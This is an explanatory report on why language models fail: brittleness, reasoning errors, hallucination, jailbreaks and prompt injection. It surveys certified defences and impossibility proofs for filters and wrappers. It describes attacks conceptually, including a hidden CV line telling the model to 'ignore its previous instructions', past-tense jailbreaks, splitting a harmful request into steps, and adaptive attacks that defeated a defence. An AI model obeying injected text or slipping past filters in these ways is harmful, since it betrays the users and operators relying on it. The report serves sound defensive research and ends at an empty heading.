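# Can empirical mitigations replace principled solutions to the robustness and reasoning failures of language models?

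## How language models fail, and what is done about it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers also build them into agents, which browse the web, write software or make purchases with little supervision. The models can solve graduate-level problems in science and mathematics, but they also make mistakes that seem strange given that ability. Adding an irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem can change the answer, and a line of text hidden in a document can divert the system reading it from its task. Developers have made such failures rarer, mostly by trying fixes and measuring which ones help. They have seldom found a method that removes the cause, and the question for this report is how much that matters.

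### How a model gets its behaviour

Training starts with a very large collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. This stage, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful.

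Developers then fine-tune the base model on smaller sets of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own outputs and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect human raters' preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Many recent models also learn in this way to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

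No programmer writes down how a language model should add numbers or when it should refuse a request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this with ordinary software, which follows hand-written instructions. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 300 papers, draws a similar contrast with older AI systems, whose designers encoded reasoning as formal rules.

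When a payroll program gets a tax calculation wrong, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it, and argue from the code that the mistake will not recur. A language model has no such line to correct, so its developers can only change the data, the scoring or the software around the model, and then test whether the behaviour improved.

### Four kinds of failure

A robust model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Brittleness is a lack of robustness to accidental changes, and it is the easiest failure to show. For example, one problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. Adding a sentence about the age of Claire's father two decades ago does not change the answer, but a language model that had solved the short version got the longer one wrong. The survey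 *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reproduces this example, which dates from 2023.

Later models cope better with some changes than with others. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 variants of 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with changes of graded severity. The stronger models handled paraphrase, typing errors and odd formatting well. But when the problem came with instructions that contradicted it, every model's accuracy fell below 80% of its normal score at some level of severity. All four also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, tending to compute a number instead of pointing out the impossibility. None of the four was a leading model by the time the study appeared, so it is a better guide to which weaknesses disappear first than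 to how the best systems perform now.

A model can be brittle without reasoning badly. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of sensitivity to the wording of prompts, included a programming task in which stray spaces split some of the words. Models copied the spaces into their code, which then would not run, although the intended logic was intact.

Errors in multi-step reasoning are different, because here nothing distracting has to happen. One problem that Song and colleagues include lists six fathers and their sons. John is the father of Paul, Paul is the father of Ben, and four similar statements make up two other families. Asked for John's grandson, a model gave Ben a probability of 0.33, and the grandsons of the other two families 0.32 and 0.31. Both of the facts it needed were in the prompt, and it was close to guessing. In another example Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the question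 is how many sisters the brother has. The model wrote out its steps, reported that it had double-checked them, and answered four. (Alice is the fifth.)

The longer a model's chain of thought, the more steps an early mistake can affect. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted a wrong calculation into a chain of thought and had models continue from there. GPT-4o-mini used the wrong value without flagging it and reached a wrong answer. Larger models were much less affected. The small Ministral 3B lost 58% of its accuracy, while GPT-5.2 lost 7%.

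A hallucination is a plausible false statement given as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace errors like this to both stages of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has learned the form of a birthday but not this particular one will produce dates of the right form. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance, as it does for students in exams marked this way.

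Prompt attacks, unlike the other three failures, require an attacker. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse. Users sometimes succeed by rephrasing the request or by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

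The attack works because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one run of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from all of them. Developers can train it to give the recruiter's instruction more weight, but as David C points out, this imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain one.

### Accident and attack

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness broadly enough to include typing errors, paraphrase, unfamiliar data and deliberate manipulation. Grouping these is reasonable because in every case the correct behaviour stays the same when the input changes. However, the definition combines two situations that differ in how informative a measured failure rate is.

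Ordinary users make typos, but they have no reason to look for the ones that make the model fail. Testers can use a sample to estimate how often such failures occur, and a developer who halves that rate roughly halves the number of failures to expect. The true rate may be much higher than the estimate if people use the model on inputs unlike those in the tests, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

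An attacker can try many times. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The success rate for a single try is therefore close to useless as a measure of the risk. Assuming independence probably also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it, learns from each refusal. Attackers can also share what they find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI products.

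David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, and that their failed attempts leave traces that a well-run system can log and act on. This is a reason to monitor systems in use, but monitoring does not let defenders predict the success rate of future attacks from that of past ones.

The same text can reach a model by accident or as an attack. It is an attack when somebody chooses it because the model fails on it. Golsefid's conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion that a careless user might leave in a prompt to a message that poses as an administrator's command.

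### What "fundamental" means

Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures into three types. Fundamental failures are usually intrinsic to the architecture of language models and affect many kinds of task. Application-specific limitations appear in a particular domain where people expect competence, such as planning a robot's movements. Robustness issues occur when performance seems adequate but proves unstable, as when renaming a variable in code changes the model's result.

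In the survey, "fundamental" describes where a failure comes from and how far it reaches, which leaves open whether anyone can remove it. One of the survey's examples is the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Researchers attribute the failure to training models only to predict later words from earlier ones. BERT, an older model that learned from the words on both sides of a gap, does not show it. Researchers have tried to reduce the problem in models trained in one direction by adding reversed versions of facts to the training data. The failure still counts as fundamental, even though it has a suspected cause and at least a partial remedy.

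The types also overlap. Song and colleagues class cognitive biases as fundamental failures, but observe that they also appear as robustness problems in a wide range of uses. One such bias is anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. The survey's scope is a more serious limit for this report, because it puts hallucination and prompt injection in an appendix on failures other than reasoning. Its taxonomy is useful for studying why a model gets arithmetic wrong, but much less useful for deciding whether arithmetic errors and attacks need the same kind of solution.

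### What developers do about it

Most of the work on these failures falls under six headings.

- Developers improve the training data, by removing harmful or faulty material and by adding variants of the same problem with new names, numbers or wording. Song and colleagues judge the added variants effective, but expensive and hard to extend beyond the domain they cover.
- In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks found against it, so that it resists them. It works, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though robustness problems persist.
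- Chain of thought lets a model split a hard problem into easier steps, which often improves arithmetic and logic; as Anand and colleagues stress, it guarantees neither that the steps are right nor that they reflect how the model reached its answer.
- Tools take over work that the model does unreliably: a calculator does the sum, a search engine supplies the fact, and a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, rejects an invalid argument.
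- Filters are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out; they block a good deal of harmful material, cost extra computing power, and have weaknesses of their own that attackers can exploit.
- Before release, developers and outside testers look for failures, both with standard sets of questions and by attacking the model themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that the worst behaviour they find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

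Developers combine these measures, hoping that one will catch failures that another misses. All of them except tools are purely empirical mitigations, which developers adopt because they lower the measured failure rate, without a guarantee that the failure won't recur. Tools are a partial exception because a calculator or proof checker does its own part of the job reliably, but the model still has to give it the right sum or theorem.

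A principled solution would either remove a known cause of a failure or guarantee its absence over a stated class of inputs. Whether mitigations can replace it involves three questions: whether a principled solution exists for any of these failures, whether one is provably impossible for some of them, and whether mitigations are enough without one. Answering one question does not settle the others, though people often argue as if it did. A proof that no model can resist every attack would not establish how often attacks succeed in practice or how much damage they do, and the lack of a solution today does not show that none is possible. The answers may also differ between a school maths problem that happens to contain an irrelevant sentence and a CV whose author has a reason to manipulate the model.

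## What would count as a principled solution

A "principled solution" to these failures could mean any of four things. It could be a proof that the failure cannot occur for any input in a stated class, a fix that removes the cause of the failure, or a fix that also works in untested cases. It could also be a design that makes the failure impossible, just as a website's calendar menu makes it impossible to enter 31 February.

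In ordinary engineering one good fix often supplies all four, but a fix for a language model may supply only some of them. If test makers stopped rewarding guesses, they would remove a known cause of hallucination, but models would still give some false answers, and nobody could predict which questions they would get wrong. Larger models often cope with misspellings that nobody tried on them, so that improvement carries over to new cases, but without a guarantee and for reasons researchers only partly understand. A developer could restrict a model that screens CVs to two outputs, "interview" and "reject". The model could then never print another candidate's salary, however someone asked, but a hidden line in a CV could still turn a rejection into an interview.

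A remedy is principled if it provides a guarantee over a stated class of inputs or removes a known cause of the failure. A design that makes a failure impossible to express also counts, because it guarantees that the failure won't occur on any input. People want principled solutions in large part because they expect them to carry over to untested cases, but carrying over doesn't by itself make a remedy principled, because testers can confirm it only for the cases they have tested.

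### How parameterised queries stop SQL injection

Database security has a well-known problem with a remedy that is principled in all four ways. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its programmer builds each command by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of text. For a visitor who types Smith, the database receives this:

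`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` produces a different command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

In this attack, called SQL injection, the visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns the whole customer list.

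A parameterised query prevents it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately.

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go: `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`.
2. The database parses this command, which means that it works out the grammatical structure, and settles what operation to perform. It will compare the name column with one value that has yet to arrive.
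3. The program sends the visitor's text as that value.
4. The database compares the value with the stored names. It does not parse the value, so a quotation mark in it is a character like any other. The database looks for a customer whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

Programmers had also tried stripping out quotation marks or blocking suspicious words, and attackers looked for spellings that the filters missed. With a parameterised query, programmers don't need to anticipate spellings. Because the database parses the command before it handles the values, they can argue that no value can alter the command, even one nobody has thought of yet.

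The guarantee has two limits. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table, so a site that lets visitors choose the table needs some other protection. Placeholders also protect only the sites whose programmers use them. According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites using SQL had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring about better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites.

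### Why prompt injection has no such remedy

David C wrote the National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 article because many security professionals were assuming that prompt injection was the same kind of problem as SQL injection. In both cases, an attacker supplies data and the system acts on it as an instruction. But a database engine distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. Parameterised queries enforce this existing distinction, which language models lack.

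In practice, a developer cannot use a placeholder for the CV. Markers that label the CV as data are just more tokens, though David C accepts that they make attacks harder. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is weaker, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

The article recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can normally fix this flaw, but David C argues that they cannot fix it in a language model. Organisations should, on this view, accept that the risk of prompt injection will remain, make it less likely, and limit the damage by restricting what the system can do. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk perhaps should not use a language model for the job.

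This argument rests on how present models work, and it is suitably cautious in claiming only "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a full remedy. It does not rule out a model that takes in instructions and data through separate channels. But a separate channel for data would not settle which sentences in a document should guide the assistant, because that depends on what the user meant. The programmer of a customer database knows beforehand that a surname should never act as a command, whereas someone who asks an assistant to follow the steps in a manual, or to deal with the requests in an email, wants some of the text to guide what the assistant does.

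### A guarantee without an explanation

Researchers can prove that a system will not fail in a certain way without knowing what causes that failure. The best-known example comes from image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. An attacker can usually fool one by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, but others broke most of them with stronger attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) took a different approach, which works with any classifier.

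Their method adds random noise to every pixel of the picture, asks the classifier for a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier, as they call the whole procedure, returns the label that comes up most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the commonest label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

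R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and the other 1% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The difference is 4.65, and a quarter of that gives R ≈ 1.16.

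The proof bounds how badly the classifier could do. Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The worst classifier that still labels 99% of the old cloud "cat" puts all its mistakes in the direction of the shift, beyond a flat boundary. For a shift of length d, it labels a share Φ(2.33 − d/σ) of the new cloud "cat", where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. With d = 1 the share is still 63%. It falls to 50%, where the vote is tied, at d = 1.16. No other classifier that fits the same two probabilities can do worse, so the result holds for all of them, including neural networks whose workings nobody understands.

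This is a full guarantee, but it removes no known cause, and the underlying classifier is as easy to fool as before. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 labelled 57% of test pictures correctly. For 37% of test pictures, the label was both correct and certified against all changes up to size 1.0. Nobody can calculate pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, accepting a chance of at most 0.1% that a certificate was wrong. A certificate shows only that the label won't change, so a wrong label can be certified too.

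### From pixels to words

A change of size 1.0 could alter a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. A change that slight hardly ever affects what a picture shows, so it is useful to rule out. Text has no agreed measure of change by which small changes rarely affect meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not approve this candidate" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make this objection to counting edits in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They cite earlier work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to jailbreak most of the leading models of the time. A certificate that covers only a few edits would miss that attack.

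Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the best measurement of the problem in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They applied smoothing to safety detectors, which are language models instructed to recognise harmful requests, by randomly replacing tokens instead of adding noise to pixels. For a detector built on GPT-4o, they could guarantee that a harmful request would still be flagged after changes to 2.02 tokens on average. They estimated by hand that an average of 2.12 tokens could be changed before a request might stop being harmful. The guarantee was therefore close to the largest that would make sense for these requests, but it was far smaller than the 20 tokens that the attacks in the same study added to a prompt. A better proof would hardly help while distance is measured in tokens.

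Even those two tokens depended on a very sensitive detector, which flagged a request if its average score over the noisy copies exceeded 0.000046 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six configurations with a threshold of 0.1, the average guarantee fell to zero. Lengthening the prompts by repeating each request five times raised the hand-estimated ceiling to 14.6 tokens, but a detector built on the smaller Llama-3-8B could certify only 6 or 7, because random noise removes important words along with unimportant ones.

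Some certificates rely on assumptions about the attacker. SmoothLLM, for example, is a defence that runs a model on several copies of a prompt with randomly altered characters and combines the responses. Its guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. The study derives a new guarantee from the weaker assumption that attacks fail with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from two known types of attack. The new guarantee holds if that assumption is true, but someone could invent an attack that survives altered characters better than those two, and only testing would reveal it.

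Safety guarantees weaken over a conversation because an attacker gets another chance with every message. If a certificate guarantees a 95% probability of safe behaviour for each turn, multiplying gives 60% for ten turns and 8% for fifty. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) improve on this by grouping similar conversation states and using the fact that most turns stay within one group. In an example with 90% per turn, their method raises the guarantee for twenty turns from 12% to 24%. They state that it covers only small edits, up to seven characters in their experiments. It does not cover attacks such as Crescendo, which lead a model towards a harmful answer through a series of reasonable-looking messages.

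It is possible to avoid measuring distance between prompts by making a promise about outputs instead. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. They add a second, "guide" model, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model proposes an answer, and the system releases it only if the main model's probability for that answer is not too many times larger than the guide's. If no proposal passes after T attempts, the system declines to answer. The probability of any particular answer y, which is N tokens long, is then at most

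2ᵏᴺ × T × G(y),

where G(y) is the probability that the guide assigns to y, and k sets how strict the comparison is.

The guide does not take the user's prompt as input, so an attacker cannot influence G(y), and the bound holds for every possible prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that the guide assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to each token of a 20-token answer about tax fraud, so the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. With k = 3 and a single attempt, the system's probability of producing that answer is at most about 10⁻²².

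This is probably the most useful of these guarantees, but it applies to one answer at a time. The same advice on tax fraud can be worded in a vast number of ways, and the probability of giving it in some form is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can neither list the forbidden answers nor calculate that sum, so they check the bound on a finite sample. An answer can also stay on the subject and still be false, as when a health chatbot recommends the wrong dose.

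### When nobody can define success

A certificate needs a precise statement of what it rules out. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that such a statement is often missing for language models. In a typical study of image classifiers, an attack succeeds if it changes each pixel by no more than 8 levels out of 255 and the classifier gives the wrong label. A program can check both conditions. A jailbreak succeeds if it makes the model produce something harmful, but harm has no formal definition. Someone without expert knowledge may be unable to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

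The limit on how much an attacker can change the input also disappears with language models. Studies of image classifiers need this limit because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label, so it doesn't show that the classifier has failed. A developer who wants a language model never to explain how to build a bomb wants this to hold for every prompt, so a proof would have to cover all prompts rather than a small neighbourhood of inputs. Some researchers think this makes the problem easier, since the model only has to avoid one behaviour regardless of context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so that no single answer contains the forbidden behaviour.

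Without a definition, researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Some of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. An attack that works on the model may also work on the judge. If a defence uses the same judge internally to block outputs it flags as unsafe, it automatically gets a perfect score, even though it lets through everything the judge misses.

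Rando and colleagues conclude that there is "little hope" of giving defences for language models principled foundations. This is convincing for jailbreaks but weaker for other failures. In a prompt injection, the attacker often has a definite aim, such as making an assistant send an email, and anyone can check whether it sent one. They recognise this, although the range of texts an attacker might use is still unlimited. Failure is even easier to define in school mathematics, because if the correct answer is that Jessica is 24, an irrelevant detail about Claire's father doesn't change it. But a clear definition doesn't guarantee a solution. Robustness to small pixel changes has been clearly defined for more than a decade, and Rando and colleagues still describe it as largely unsolved.

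Schwinn and colleagues propose that researchers choose objectives they can measure. A study might test whether a model can be made to use slurs, rather than whether it resists harmful requests in general, because slurs are much easier to detect than harm. They also suggest training a model to reveal a secret key only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, and could compare attack methods by whether they find it. The paper also calls for more work on models that anyone can download, since companies change their own models without notice, and for public leaderboards that rank defences under the same conditions.

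The proposal would make it possible to recognise a principled solution if someone found one, which is hard at present. However, Schwinn and colleagues concede that a solution to the simplified problem may not help with the real one. For example, image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes failed when attackers altered the colours. People discovered the past-tense jailbreak by experimenting with real models, and automatic attacks had not revealed it. In randomised smoothing, researchers were able to prove a theorem because they agreed to measure distance in pixels, but the theorem does not cover anything that pixel distance leaves out.

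### Three hard cases

Researchers discovered the benefits of chain of thought by trial. Theorists later proved that the extra steps allow longer computations than a model can complete while producing a single token. The proofs identified one cause of failure that the technique removes, but they didn't change the technique, so it would be odd to say that they made it principled. Writing out the steps is a principled remedy when a model fails because a problem needs more consecutive steps than it can perform at once. It is an empirical mitigation for wrong answers in general, because the model may still write a wrong step.

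A certificate can be principled under the definition and still be too narrow to be useful. A detector that flags every prompt as harmful provably catches every rewording of a harmful request, but it is useless. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the certified number of changes to text after a fixed opening becomes infinite once the noise replaces all of that text, but by then the detector cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on both the class of inputs it covers and how much usefulness is lost to obtain it. The same certificate may also be worth more against accidents than against attacks. A guarantee that covers changes to one or two tokens could cover many typing errors, which are often that small, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to so few changes.

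A filter that has never failed is the hardest of these cases to judge, because it can look the same as a filter that cannot fail. If a filter makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs from ordinary users, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such inputs is below about 0.1%. This is valuable evidence, but the filter is still an empirical mitigation, because the evidence only limits how often it is likely to fail, and only while the inputs continue to resemble the sample.

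A perfect record is even weaker evidence when someone is attacking the model. Chen and colleagues tested a defence called Self-reminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, on Llama-2-7B. The model refused all 50 harmful requests under each of six kinds of attack, but those attacks had been prepared without access to the defence. When the researchers adjusted the wording of one attack against the complete system, the refusal rate fell from 100% to zero. Their automatic check looked only for refusal phrases, so it did not establish that every answer was harmful. They add that real attackers usually know less about a system than the researchers did, so the defence may still be useful in practice.

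## Proofs that prompt attacks cannot be ruled out

Tests cannot prove that a language model will resist every attack, but it might be possible to prove that no defence will stop every attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) treats this as settled in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*: "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", though he adds that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper Schneier had linked was about jailbreaks and did not prove prevention impossible, and that "alternative architectures seem possible".

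Who is right depends on what the proofs assume. Four sets of theorems, from 2023 to 2026, cover programs that rewrite prompts, filters that screen them, models trained to behave well, and how current models mix instructions with data.

### Programs that rewrite prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model. They score each prompt by how far the model's response departs from safe behaviour, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a chosen threshold. They make three assumptions.

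- The wrapper is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites. The score also changes gradually from one prompt to the next.
- The wrapper preserves usefulness, in the sense that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- The space of prompts is connected, which means that it is all in one piece, and it contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

Under these assumptions, no wrapper can bring every prompt below the threshold. To see why, suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its score equals that number, and the threshold is 0.5.

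1. The wrapper leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, because they are all safe.
2. These numbers get closer and closer to 0.5, so by continuity their rewrites must get closer and closer to the rewrite of 0.5.
3. Their rewrites are the numbers themselves, so the rewrite of 0.5 has to be 0.5.
4. A score of 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper has failed on this prompt.

The same argument works in any connected space, because a safe region that does not fill the space must have an edge. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

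The guaranteed failure is very small, since the prompt scores exactly at the threshold. As Bhatt and colleagues point out, this is harmless if a response at the threshold is a polite refusal. They need a further condition to show that a whole region of prompts stays clearly unsafe. Let G be the rate at which the score rises with distance from the edge into the unsafe region. Let K be the largest factor by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ the most it can change the score per unit of distance that it moves a prompt. At a distance d from the edge prompt, the wrapper can move a prompt by at most (K + 1)d, so it can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. If G is greater than ℓ(K + 1), the score rises by more than the wrapper can lower it, and the prompt stays unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate G at about 5 and ℓ(K + 1) at about 2, but for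 a hypothetical wrapper, not one in use.

Continuity is the most doubtful assumption, because text comes in separate strings and nothing lies between "approve" and "approves". If we treat strings as isolated points, every wrapper is continuous, but the space is no longer connected and the theorem does not apply. Bhatt and colleagues reply that the scores of a finite set of prompts can always be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. That is true, but the prompt at the edge may then lie between strings, where no attacker can type it.

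They also prove a version for finite sets that doesn't assume continuity. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone and makes every prompt safe must give two different prompts the same rewrite. If it turns the unsafe prompt A into the safe prompt B, it also leaves B unchanged, so nobody looking only at the rewrite can tell whether an attack took place. This is a minor limitation, since a developer can log prompts before rewriting them.

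Many real defences are deliberately discontinuous. For example, a filter that blocks everything above a certain score jumps suddenly at that score. Bhatt and colleagues mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to 82 kinds of prompt on a grid, and 66 of the 82 were unsafe. A simulated wrapper that could jump up to eight squares left none unsafe.

The theorem also does not limit what retraining can achieve, because retraining changes the scores. A wrapper around the retrained model faces the same obstacle only if some prompts are still unsafe. In the earlier measurements that Bhatt and colleagues use, GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.5, so the theorem did not apply to it with the threshold at 0.5. They exclude training, new architectures, output filters and human review from their result. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*, a practical guide, likewise describes the result as a narrower theorem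 about wrappers that leaves training open.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

The theorem about continuous wrappers does not apply to a filter that accepts some prompts and rejects others. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, derive a limit on such filters based on computing power. In their setting, a developer places a filter in front of an untrusted model. The filter may learn from experiments on the model but cannot access its weights. It must run much faster than the model and let through nearly all prompts from a varied source of innocent ones.

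The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a minimum time to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel. If they exist, a prompt can contain information that the model has time to extract but the filter does not. A harmful prompt can then be indistinguishable from an innocent one to any filter without time to solve the puzzle, so the filter must treat them alike.

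So for some models, no fast prompt filter works. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, and they do not show that any model in use resembles it. A developer needs a filter only for its own model. Ball and colleagues answer that flaws that look contrived have mattered before. In 2016 thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had seemed theoretical. That is a good reason to check whether real models have the weakness described in the proof, but it isn't evidence that they do.

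The requirement that the filter be faster than the model is realistic, since developers want to screen millions of prompts with little compute, but they could choose a slower filter. Ball and colleagues argue that a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model. However, two powerful models that seldom fail on the same prompt may be safer together than either is alone, and some uses would justify the compute needed to run both.

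They also prove stronger results, in which no practical filter works at any speed, but these assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. Clive Robinson, another reader of Schneier's post, similarly defended the claim of impossibility by arguing that two parties who share information can always hide messages from an observer. An ordinary attacker who plants text in a web page has no such arrangement with the model.

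Ball and colleagues show that for every model, there is a similar model and a standard of harm for which no efficient output filter can separate harmful outputs from safe ones. In the proof, they choose a standard of harm that is very hard to check. If a company only wants to stop its assistant from emailing people outside the company, the check is easy and the theorem is irrelevant. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside a model's internals, but their theorems support only the weaker conclusion that such filters can't guarantee safety for every possible model.

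### Behaviour that training makes rare

Limits on wrappers and filters would matter much less if training alone could make a model safe. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training doesn't make a model safe if it only makes bad behaviour rare. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved source of text, where the bad source has a weight α that may be tiny but is above zero. They assume that the bad source behaves badly after any prompt, and that the two sources remain distinguishable, so that each sentence from the bad source gives, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence β that it came from there.

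The rest is Bayes' rule. The prompt acts as evidence about which source the text is coming from. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β, and repeated multiplication will overcome any starting odds. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

is enough to bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

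With β = 5, which is at the low end of their estimates for Llama models, and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about four sentences if α is one in a million and about seven if α is one in a trillion. So if training makes the behaviour a million times rarer, the attacker needs only about three more sentences.

The same framework covers other precautions. Generating 1,000 responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds log(1,000)/β, or about 1.4 sentences, to the guaranteed length. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the prompt can add more, because the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

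Any probability distribution can be split into a better-behaved and a worse-behaved part, so the mixture itself assumes very little. The strong assumption is that α stays the same however long the text becomes. Suppose training produced a model whose next sentence had at most a 1% chance of being bad, even after a long run of bad sentences. The probability of n bad sentences in a row would then be at most 0.01ⁿ, which soon falls below any fixed α, so the mixture could not contain a source that always behaves badly. The theorem therefore applies to models that tend to continue bad text once there is enough of it. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, did this in the paper's experiments, where about three sentences were enough to reverse its trained agreeableness. Those experiments used a separately trained model as a stand-in for the bad source, because nobody can extract the real one.

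The theorem covers a retrained model only if this assumption still holds after retraining. Wolf and colleagues accept that the theorem would not apply to a behaviour that had been removed altogether, that limiting prompt length might help, and that their analysis does not cover methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. Their estimate of β was about five times larger for the fine-tuned model than for the base model. They conjecture from this that training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

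### Instructions and data in one stream

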